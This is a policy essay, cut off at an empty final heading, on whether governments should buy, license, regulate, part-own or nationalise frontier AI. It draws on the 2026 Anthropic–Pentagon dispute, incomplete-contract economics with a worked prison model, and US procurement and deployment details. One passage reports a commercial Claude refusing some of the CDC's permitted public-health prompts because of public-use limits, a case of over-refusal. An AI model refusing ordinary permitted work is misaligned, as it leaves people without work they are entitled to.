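# Frontier AI and the State: Strategic Infrastructure or Contracted Service

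## What governments are choosing between

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems people build on them. A few private companies make these models. The main American ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Governments have become large users. The US military is adopting commercial AI for recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and target selection (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded each of the four companies a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Open's *The Claude War*. By September 2026 it was giving 3 million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok, alongside Gemini, through its GenAI.mil platform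 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

In each of these cases the government is a customer. It could instead be a regulator with special powers over the companies, a part-owner, a full owner, or a developer itself. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use brought these alternatives into political debate. They are hard to compare because a frontier AI system has several layers, which rarely have the same owner.

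### The layers of a frontier AI system

Frontier AI runs on specialised chips, housed in data centres that draw as much power as a city. The company that develops a model may own little of this infrastructure. Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and that it would spend over $100 billion on Amazon's technology over the next ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, added $5 billion with that agreement, and may add up to $20 billion more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Amazon's accounts, which describe nonvoting preferred stock, so Amazon has no shareholder vote on how Anthropic uses the chips and money it supplies.

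Next, the developer uses the chips to train the model on a very large body of data, adjusting it until it performs well. The developer then trains it further to behave as intended. Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are the most valuable part of the stack to steal and the obvious part for a government to want.

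But a government that obtained only the weights of today's best model would have an excellent system this year and a dated one soon after. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which resolved most of the lawsuit that followed the Anthropic quarrel, a deployed Claude model is static. It does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. To train a successor itself, the government would also need staff, data and machines.

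Who can monitor or interfere with a model's use depends a good deal on where inference happens, meaning where the trained model is run to get answers or actions. For the ordinary commercial Claude, Anthropic has safeguards that detect use it considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic hands Claude Gov, the national-security version, to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and outside cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before use. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The customer still agrees to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a purely contractual limit because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

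The difference mattered in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had bought a version with limits meant for the general public, and nobody had decided to obstruct its work. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

The top layer is the software that connects a model to a government's own data and shows the results to officials or officers. The leading military example is the Maven Smart System, a command and control platform that American forces use in targeting. It holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been among its tools. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir, a data analytics company, owns it and licenses it to the military, according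 to Toh and Mullins. This layer also attracts larger sums than the models do. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the US Army gave Palantir a contract for data and AI tools worth up to $10 billion in 2025. That ceiling is fifty times that of any one of the four model contracts from the same year. Actual spending may differ from the ceilings, and the contracts differ in scope, but the gap suggests that a debate confined to the model companies misses much of what the Pentagon buys.

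Some companies operate at several layers. Google makes a frontier model and also shares a Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If a ministry switches models, the old and new ones might both run in the same company's data centres.

### Seven arrangements

The table lists seven options for a state, roughly in order of how much the state takes on. They concern the model itself, and others may still control the chips and the connecting software under any of them.

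| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sets the limits on use | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the supplier's servers | Supplier, often on a cloud company's machines | Supplier, through its usage policy and live safeguards | Government, as a customer | Either side, under the contract; the supplier can also cut access |
| Licensed model on government servers | Government or its contractor has a copy; supplier keeps ownership | Both sides, by contract; supplier has little technical means of enforcement | Government, for the licence and the computing | Government at any time; supplier can end the licence and withhold new models |
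| Priority orders | Supplier | Supplier, unless an order can lawfully override its terms | Government, order by order | Government |
| Regulation as critical infrastructure | Supplier | Supplier, within rules the state makes | Mostly the supplier and its customers | State, by changing the rules; supplier, by leaving the business |
| Minority share | Company | Company; a non-voting share gives the state no say | State, in cash or in kind | State, by selling its share |
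| Full takeover | State | State | State, for any compensation and then for running costs and new models | State |
| Government-built model | State | State | State, for everything from chips to staff | State |

The cheapest way for a government to use a frontier model is to buy access through the supplier's servers. The government gets each new model as soon as the supplier offers it, but the supplier can cut off access. Running a licensed copy on government servers removes that risk, though the government still has to go back to the supplier for new versions. A government can also run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and no supplier can then withdraw the government's copy.

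Priority orders are issued under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and direct industrial supply for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the act to make it supply Claude without the company's restrictions. The table includes an "unless" because Hegseth chose a different measure, so no court has had to decide whether the act allows this in Anthropic's case.

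A minority share can be entirely passive, though people often mistake it for a step towards control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company so that citizens can share in the profits, and Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), favours stakes of this kind, with capped votes or none, held in a fund separate from the ministries that buy and regulate AI. These conditions address a conflict of interest, since a state that profits from a company may treat it leniently. A share on these terms would bring in money without changing the limits on use.

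States do combine these arrangements. Kalash argues that nationalisation of AI has in a sense already begun, through subsidies, export controls, dependence on procurement, security vetoes and equity. This is a very broad use of the word, because none of those measures transfers the model weights to the state, and most leave the company free to decide what its product is for. But they do show that a government can gain considerable influence over a developer without announcing a choice between the arrangements in the table.

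The table leaves out the law, which applies to every option in it. If a contract allows the government "any lawful use" of a model, the supplier adds no limits of its own, and only statutes and courts limit what the government can do with it. This is even more true when the state owns the model.

### Two meanings of "infrastructure"

Much of the argument for a larger state role depends on the claim that frontier AI is now infrastructure. That word has two meanings in American policy, and each supports the option in a different row of the table.

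In the 1980s, "infrastructure" meant public works, largely things the state built and owned. The Congressional Research Service's history of the term, *Critical Infrastructure and Key Assets* (2004), quotes a 1983 definition from the Congressional Budget Office that included "high public investment at all levels of government". Highways, sewers, airports and water supply qualified. A later report from the same office left out private rail service and waste sites that were primarily the responsibility of private parties.

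Fear of terrorism changed the meaning of "infrastructure" in the mid-1990s. In 1996 President Clinton signed an order listing systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's defence or economic security. The list included telecommunications, electric power and banking systems, most of them owned by private companies. The definition now depended on the damage a failure would cause, regardless of who owned the system, and the government's task was to prevent that failure. Critical infrastructure is now a formal legal status based on this second meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) counts 16 designated sectors, in which federal agencies work with the owners largely through voluntary partnerships.

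Someone who calls AI "infrastructure" may mean that the state should keep it running or that the state should own it, and evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) is typical of work that uses the term loosely. It compares frontier models with railroads, steel and telecommunications, and predicts that governments that rely on them will seek influence over their use. The prediction is reasonable, but it establishes only that the state has a strong interest in how the models are used. That interest doesn't by itself justify state ownership, just as the importance of banks doesn't mean the Treasury should own every bank.

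Opponents of state involvement also treat government management and government ownership as one proposal. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a recurring demand that powerful technology be "centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government", and rejects both. Yet many people could accept management and reject ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman avoids this ambiguity by likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. If the comparison is sound, the argument leads directly to government ownership.

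### From directing industry to buying from it

The US government has not always been a customer of this kind. During the Second World War, its planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons, allocating scarce materials and setting prices and wages. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA says the Pentagon used to either build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production. By the end of the 1970s the government was outsourcing more of its technology development, and the trend accelerated in the 1980s and 1990s. Officials expected commercial competition to deliver faster and cheaper innovation. Toh and Mullins write that the government also shed much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the suppliers merged into a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not come down. Toh and Mullins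 use this history to argue that the government should rebuild its own expertise, though they would still have it buy commercial technology where that saves money.

Frontier AI fits this history only in part, because private companies developed it with their own investors' money and mainly for other customers, rather than taking it over from the government. The Pentagon is also a small customer. A two-year contract with a $200 million ceiling comes to at most $100 million a year, about a hundredth of what Anthropic has promised to spend each year on Amazon's technology alone. Anthropic's revenue was running above $30 billion a year when it made that promise. An official who threatens to take the Pentagon's business elsewhere therefore has much less influence than a wartime planner who could decide what a factory received and what it could charge. This helps explain why the argument has turned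 to legal powers and ownership.

### Four tests

Any of the seven arrangements can sound attractive if one looks only at the problem it solves. Four tests make the comparison fairer.

Control means the power to decide what the system may do, including in cases nobody foresaw when the parties signed the contract. It also requires the ability to inspect the system. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to check how its suppliers' proprietary systems perform, and an official who cannot check a system has only weak control over it, whatever the contract's terms.

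Security means protecting a model's weights from theft and the running system from sabotage. The threats come from foreign spies, criminals and disloyal insiders, and they apply to a government data centre as much as to a company's.

A government's dependence on a supplier can be judged by what happens when the supplier refuses, fails or raises its price, and by how long it would take to replace. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Having several suppliers protects a government if one of them refuses, but offers less protection against problems in a cloud or data platform that they all share.

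Readiness, the last test, is whether soldiers and officials have a good enough model, working and connected to their data, on the day they need it. It often conflicts with the other three. A supplier can't interfere with a copy on a sealed government network, but that copy falls further behind newer models until someone tests and installs a replacement. Keeping three suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them but leaves three sets of weights to guard. A state that builds its own model gains the most control in principle, but its forces would be worse equipped for as long as that model trailed commercial ones.

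## Why buying and owning lead to different results

The economics of "make or buy" (whether to produce something in-house or purchase it) starts from the observation that no contract can settle in advance everything a government might want from its supplier. If one could, it would hardly matter whether the state bought its AI or owned it. Officials could write the same instructions into a purchase contract or into public employees' job descriptions, attach the same rewards, and get the same result.

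### Who decides what the contract left out

Economists call a contract with gaps incomplete. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) separates the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, the power to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In its simplest example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run worthwhile. The contract doesn't provide for one, so whoever owns the press decides. If the printer owns it, the publisher can probably still get the extra copies, but the printer can charge for agreeing.

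Grossman and Hart also assume that a change of ownership doesn't by itself give anyone more information. A buyer can demand an audit of an independent supplier just as it can audit a subsidiary, unless the contract omits audits. In that case, the right to refuse one is a residual right. So a government that can't inspect an AI company's systems may need a contract that provides for inspections more than it needs to own the company.

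A similar gap opens when a ministry finds a use for an AI model that neither side had in mind when they signed the contract. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the supplier can decide whether to allow that use.

### Hold-up

Gaps in a contract do little damage until one side has committed itself and can't easily walk away. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, because coal with a lot of ash is cheap to mine but costly to burn, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owners can foresee hold-up even if they can't foresee that ash will be the cause, so they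 may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs.

*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) traces the trouble with contracts to investment that has much less value outside one particular relationship. Standard goods pose few such hazards, since buyer and seller can both find someone else. With specialised equipment or skills, many firms may compete for the first contract, but the winner and the customer then adapt to each other until each is the other's only good option, which Williamson calls a bilateral monopoly. A ministry that has connected its data to one company's AI and retrained its staff around it has moved some way towards this.

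The power plant could also buy the mine. It could then order the manager to supply the low-ash coal, and replace a manager who refused. But the manager, now an employee, needs the owner's permission to try a better way of mining, and the owner can demand part of the gain in return. The manager therefore has less reason to look for better ways. Ownership protects the investment of the party that gains control but weakens the other party's incentives.

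An owner can't avoid this problem by promising to leave the acquired business alone except when intervention would clearly help. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains why that promise isn't credible. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits, claim that an unnecessary intervention was needed, and keep more than the agreed share of the benefits. The managers can neglect equipment they no longer own, and the neglect will take time to show. The same doubt applies if a state takes over an AI company and promises to let it run exactly as before.

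### The prison analysis

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, turned this reasoning into a test for public services, with prisons as their main case. A government and the manager of a facility sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager then chooses how much effort to spend on cutting costs (e) and how much on raising quality (i). The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or to require the improvements. Society's benefit B and the manager's production cost C are:

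B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on quality adds β(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvements. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, so the manager bears e + i on top of C.

The paper assumes that savings and improvements both have diminishing returns: the first bit of effort has a very large effect, and each further bit adds less. It also assumes that the harm b grows at a steady or rising rate, and that c′(e) ≥ b′(e), where the prime means the effect of one more unit of effort, so a further cut never does more harm than it saves. (This last condition conflicts with the others if it must hold for every possible e, since c′ falls towards zero while b′ never falls. It can still hold up to the private contractor's choice, which is the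 largest e in the comparison.) Both sides can observe efforts, savings and harm, but they can't put them in the contract because neither side can prove them in court.

In the efficient outcome, effort of each kind continues until one more unit brings society exactly what it costs:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

Suppose a private contractor owns the facility. It can introduce a cost cut without asking anyone, and it keeps the whole saving. An unplanned improvement is different, because the government will pay for it only under a new agreement, and the paper assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives:

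c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The contractor ignores the harm b, so it cuts costs too much. It also invests too little in quality because it receives only half the reward.

If the government owns the facility, the manager needs approval for changes of both kinds. The two sides then bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i), and the harm counts again. But the manager's bargaining position is weaker. Once colleagues know an idea, the government can replace the person who had it and still realise a fraction 1 − λ of the gain. Only the remaining fraction λ is open to bargaining, and the manager gets half of that. The conditions become:

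(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

A public manager does too little of everything, because even an irreplaceable one (λ = 1, the maximum) has only half the efficient incentive.

As an example, let c(e) = 8√e, b(e) = e, β(i) = 12√i and λ = 2/3, with all values in millions of dollars. The private contractor cuts costs until 4/√e = 1, so e = 16, and works on quality until 3/√i = 1, so i = 9. The public manager's conditions are (1/3)(4/√e − 1) = 1 and 2/√i = 1, so e = 1 and i = 4. The efficient levels are e = 4 and i = 36.

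| | Efficient | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting effort e | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Quality effort i | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Savings c(e) | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| Harm to quality b(e) | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Improvements β(i) | 72 | 36 | 24 |
| Net gain after effort costs | 44 | 27 | 26 |

Private ownership comes out ahead by 27 to 26, and both are far below 44. The contractor saves 32, but 16 of lost quality and 16 of effort cancel out that benefit to society, so all of the contractor's net gain comes from innovation.

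In the original example, private ownership wins 27 to 26, but changing the assumptions can reverse that result or widen the margin. If improvements are worth half as much (β = 6√i), public ownership wins 11 to 6.75. If they are worth twice as much, private ownership wins 108 to 86. If a contract could somehow remove the harm and keep the savings, private ownership would win 43 to about 29. If the public manager were irreplaceable, public ownership would win about 34 to 27.

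These cases match the paper's general results. Private provision is better when cost-cutting does little harm, or when there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better when the harm from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either innovation matters little or public employees have incentives almost as strong as a contractor's. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

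Hart and colleagues' evidence on prisons is suggestive but limited. Private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper, mostly because of lower labour costs. One private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries in fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state nevertheless rated all three highly in its evaluation, and the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

The formulas leave out competition. If users can judge quality and go elsewhere, a private supplier loses money for every cost cut that harms quality and earns the full value of every improvement. Hart and colleagues conclude that private supply is then efficient. They are more doubtful about the benefits of competition when the government buys on everyone's behalf. The government can replace a bad contractor, but it could equally replace a bad public team, so this kind of competition isn't clearly a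 reason to use a private supplier.

### Where frontier AI falls

The 1997 paper predates frontier AI by decades, so we can only apply it to AI by inference, but two of its examples are close. Hart and colleagues favour buying weapons from private firms, because design innovation is extremely valuable and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They favour keeping foreign policy in government, because nobody can list in advance what diplomats will have to do, and a private foreign ministry could charge for every change of policy. Buying an AI model is much like buying weapons, but a government's future uses for the model are nearly as hard to list as the future tasks of diplomats.

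The pace of innovation is a reason to buy, and probably a stronger one than the formulas suggest. In the formulas, the government is the facility's only possible customer, but Anthropic's annual revenue was several hundred times what its Pentagon contract could bring in. When a developer makes its model better at programming or analysis, other customers pay for the improvement, so the developer doesn't have to settle for half the gain in a bargain with one ministry. Those customers can also leave if general quality drops.

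Other customers have no reason to demand qualities that only a government wants. These might include reliable behaviour in a rare military situation, detailed records for official inspectors, or support for an old version on a sealed network. A developer short of engineers has good reason to cut back on this work, and officials may not know what to specify until something goes wrong. The harm from cost-cutting, b(e), could be large for this part of the work even if it is small for the product as a whole. A single answer for all of "AI" therefore seems wrong to me, because the case for buying general ability is much stronger than the case for relying on a supplier for everything built around it.

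A government has more reason to own an asset, or at least possess it, when it cannot foresee how it will need to use it. Hart and colleagues imagine a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons and withholds them in an emergency until the government pays. A general could try something similar, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a breach of contract, and by then it might be too late. A government that uses an AI model on the supplier's servers has a milder version of this problem. Running a licensed copy on its own machines postpones the bargaining until the next upgrade.

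Hold-up is worse when there are few suppliers. The Pentagon's decision to spread its work across several companies is like building a power plant between several mines. The Pentagon accepts some extra cost so that no single supplier can dictate the price.

Ownership would also give the state less control than it appears to if the staff are hard to replace. Hart notes that buying the coal mine achieves little when its manager is indispensable, because the manager can demand a huge pay rise for following the new owner's orders. Williamson's 1979 paper repeats Michael Polanyi's story of a machine for blowing light bulbs that was imported into Hungary and failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. A state that acquired model weights and computers without the people who knew how to train the next model could have the same problem.

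Oddly, the case for public ownership in the prison analysis is stronger when staff are irreplaceable, because they can bargain for a larger share of what their ideas are worth. But this holds only if the government will pay them that share, and the analysis leaves out rival employers they could join.

### What US law reserves to officials

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, bars agencies from using contracts for "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials may do. FAR's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) gives twenty examples, including commanding military forces, conducting foreign relations, directing intelligence operations, deciding agency policy and awarding contracts.

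Contractors may do work close to those decisions, including analysing strategy options for officials who are developing policy, supporting the drafting of regulations, evaluating other contractors and giving legal advice. Under the regulation, such work can come near the forbidden category, depending on how the contractor does it and how the agency supervises it. Before an agency invites bids, an official must therefore state in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental function. The official must consider how far the circumstances restrict officials' discretion and responsibility.

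The list produces some odd results for AI. It expressly reserves interviewing applicants for federal jobs to government employees, so a contractor's chatbot that held those interviews could raise a more obvious legal problem than one that drafted options for a war, because an official would still formally choose among the options. If officers approve a system's recommendations faster than they can examine them, the written assessment ought to address that, though the subpart sets no test for it.

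The subpart also doesn't settle who should own the technology. It covers service contracts, doesn't mention AI, and reserves functions for officials but not the tools they use. A general who uses privately owned software is still in command. A supplier's usage policy may deny the general a tool, but that doesn't put the supplier in command of troops. The model text for an overhaul of the FAR makes minor wording changes to the lists and keeps the same approach.

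### What the theory leaves out

Hart himself doubts the theory's foundations. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could make ownership unnecessary by writing into their contract a procedure, with fines for false claims, that would later reveal the true costs. Hart knows of no real contract that does this. He suspects that people aren't as rational as the theory requires. If so, ownership still matters in practice, but the formal argument for it is weaker.

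Military secrecy also undermines the prison analysis's assumption that both sides have all the relevant information when they bargain. Anthropic can't see what users ask Claude Gov, and the Pentagon may not see what a company did in training. When the two sides can't observe the harm or the benefit, they may fail to reach a deal that would suit them both, or agree to a bad one.

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, doubts that public ownership makes officials more enterprising. He also points out that the analysis considers only the manager's effort and ignores investment by the government. That omission is serious for AI, because a ministry has to reorganise its data and working methods before it gets much from a model, and fear of hold-up may discourage it from doing so.

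The main analysis assumes that the government wants what is good for society. Hart and colleagues also consider two kinds of self-interested politician. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a facility than a manager will pay for an insecure public job. Politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little. Neither case covers a government that uses a capable AI system to spy on its opponents. In that case, a supplier's power to refuse, which counts as hold-up in the theory, could protect the public, and state ownership would remove that power.

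Refusal on principle also fits the theory badly because hold-up is a dispute about price. The mine's owner will supply the cleaner coal for enough money, and the two sides argue over who gets the gain. If a developer won't permit a use at any price, there is no gain to split, and whoever has control decides whether the use happens as well as who pays. The closest model in this literature, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton and summarised by Hart, involves an investor and a manager. The manager cares about things that can't be transferred with money, such as a vision for the company, and under some assumptions the best contract moves control to the investor only in specified circumstances. A government and a developer could try something similar, with the developer setting the limits on use in ordinary times and the state setting them in a defined emergency. They would have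 to define the emergency in advance, and that definition would have gaps too.

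## How governments buy frontier AI

How much a contract leaves open depends partly on its type. US agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets agencies buy what companies already sell on the open market, on commercial terms, so the supplier's standard conditions are the natural starting point. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since told agencies to buy more commercial products and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *OMB Issues Memo to Increase Commercial Procurement Across Federal Agencies*.

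The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the regulation. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier has whatever rights it negotiated. Whether a limit on use is enforceable therefore depends partly on which kind of agreement the parties signed.

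The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies sought an AI system, while others hadn't asked for AI but accepted a company's offer. Some bought a product, such as software, and others bought a service, in which the supplier provides answers and other outputs for as long as the agency pays. An agency that buys a service keeps little once it stops paying.

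### The award

In July 2025, the Pentagon made four awards worth up to $200 million each. Their purpose, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), was to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Anthropic's award, according to Tillipman, was a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes.

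The Pentagon received access to the companies' technology and help from their staff. The announcement does not mention handing over model weights. The office also hoped the companies would better understand national security needs, and a supplier that has learned those needs at public expense is well placed to win the next contract.

Military staff could already use commercial models through other routes, including an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, a Pentagon analytics platform called Advana, and the Maven Smart System. So an officer may be using a developer's model under a Pentagon contract that the developer never signed.

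### What the government spends

An award's ceiling is a poor guide to what the government will pay, and so is the combined ceiling of many awards. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza put agencies' commitments to AI contracts at $7.2 billion, up from $675 million in their 2024 figures. The contracts' potential value if agencies used them in full rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, so agencies have committed about 8% of the potential total.

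The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 per cent of their potential value. The companies with the largest totals include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which mostly build systems for government or advise it. Dawson and colleagues list none of the four frontier developers among the leading companies.

Some of the growth comes from the method. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* searched the Leadership Connect database for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. This search includes a large data contract that mentions AI once, but misses a model bought as part of something labelled "software". If officials and suppliers now use the term more readily, the total rises even when the work stays the same. The 2024 baseline also comes from an earlier Brookings study with data only up to August 2023, so the tenfold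 rise took longer than the dates suggest.

Estimates of federal AI spending depend heavily on the method used. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion of commitments over the three fiscal years, with growth of only 6 per cent. The earlier Brookings study found that commitments more than doubled over a partly overlapping period, from a much smaller base. Federal AI spending has probably risen a great deal since 2024, but estimates of the exact multiple are unreliable.

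### Security authorisation

A model can't run on a military network until an official authorises it. The Pentagon sorts data and cloud services into impact levels. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 covers classified data, and level 7 covers top secret and other especially sensitive material. Authorisation gives the government some assurance that the hosting environment can protect the data, but it doesn't cover the quality of the model's answers.

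It also affects competition, because a company that has gone through the process can sell to users whom its rivals can't yet reach. For a time, Anthropic was the only one of the four developers with models in the Pentagon's classified work, through its partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Although the Pentagon nominally had four suppliers, it had only one for classified work, where replacing a supplier was hardest.

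In May 2026 the Pentagon tried to change this by signing agreements with eight companies to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. It describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Some reports list seven companies because the Pentagon added Oracle later the same day.

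Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the companies in the Pentagon's eight agreements included open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. They aren't all interchangeable, because an infrastructure company can't replace a model developer that withdraws. The announcement didn't include prices, and DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies were still waiting for full authorisation.

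### Deployment through a shared platform

Pentagon staff use suppliers' AI models for unclassified work through the department's own platform, GenAI.mil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and doing research among the platform's intended uses. The Pentagon decides who may log in and which models they see, while Google and the other suppliers keep the models.

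The number of AI users at the Pentagon grew from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June, Michael said in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the end of August it had reached 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

These user counts don't measure how much anyone relies on the platform. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. That is roughly 3 to 15 prompts per user per month, which for most people is occasional use. The Pentagon also reported hundreds of thousands of agents (small automated assistants that users build), but in August a Google executive who worked on the project put the number at 100,000. The two sources may define an agent differently.

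The platform took longer to offer a choice of supplier. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February. The Pentagon announced access to ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, more than six months later.

### Deployment through an integrator: the Maven Smart System

For targeting and command, the military usually gets AI through another company rather than directly from the developer. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get technology companies' help in using AI to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence. Google was the main partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Toh and Mullins observe that the controversy led to debate about automated warfare but hardly any about whether the government should outsource this capability.

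The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. American taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The US military gets a working platform, the right to use it, and any improvements Palantir makes. Palantir keeps the remaining rights, so the Pentagon needs its agreement for any change the licence doesn't cover. Palantir also licenses the system to allied forces and collects the fees.

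This arrangement may be a reasonable bargain. Palantir has more reason to improve a product it can sell to others, and a government that insisted on owning the code might have paid more for a worse platform. No public comparison settles the point. The stronger objection is about data, because each sensor feed connected to the platform makes it harder to leave. Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its capacity in data systems in particular.

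An integrator also complicates the limits on how a model can be used. The developer may have one agreement with the Pentagon and a separate commercial agreement with the integrator, and the two may grant different rights. In that case, Tillipman notes, the developer's agreement with the Pentagon may not fully determine how soldiers use the model.

### Terms of use

The Pentagon's general position on usage limits dates from *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026) that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. It separately tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also makes "model objectivity" a main criterion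 for purchases and leaves officials to work out how to measure it.

The separate sentence on models goes further than the clause, because a model can refuse a request that the contract permits. Tillipman reads that sentence as covering technical safeguards as well as written terms. On that reading, a supplier could accept the clause and still fail to meet the requirement on models if its model refused a lawful military request.

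Anthropic refused the clause, and OpenAI signed a deal in late February. OpenAI's published terms allow any lawful use and refer to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence work. Anthropic had wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. The two approaches differ in who interprets the limits, since under OpenAI's terms the Pentagon interprets the law and acts on its interpretation first.

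After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced an amendment in a social media post. The new wording forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "intentionally", the published wording leaves it unclear whether the ban applies when an analyst asks about a foreign network and the answer includes details of Americans who happened to be in contact with it.

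OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says it runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of access and monitoring, and can update the filters that block forbidden uses. These controls may be more effective than the contract wording, because a filter works at the moment of use, while a legal claim takes months or years. But the published terms leave open what happens when a filter blocks a lawful use. Altman has also told employees that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

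The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing a request on the basis of the supplier's own policies. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA's advance notice of its June 2026 contract changes did not include an AI clause.

### Updates and renewal

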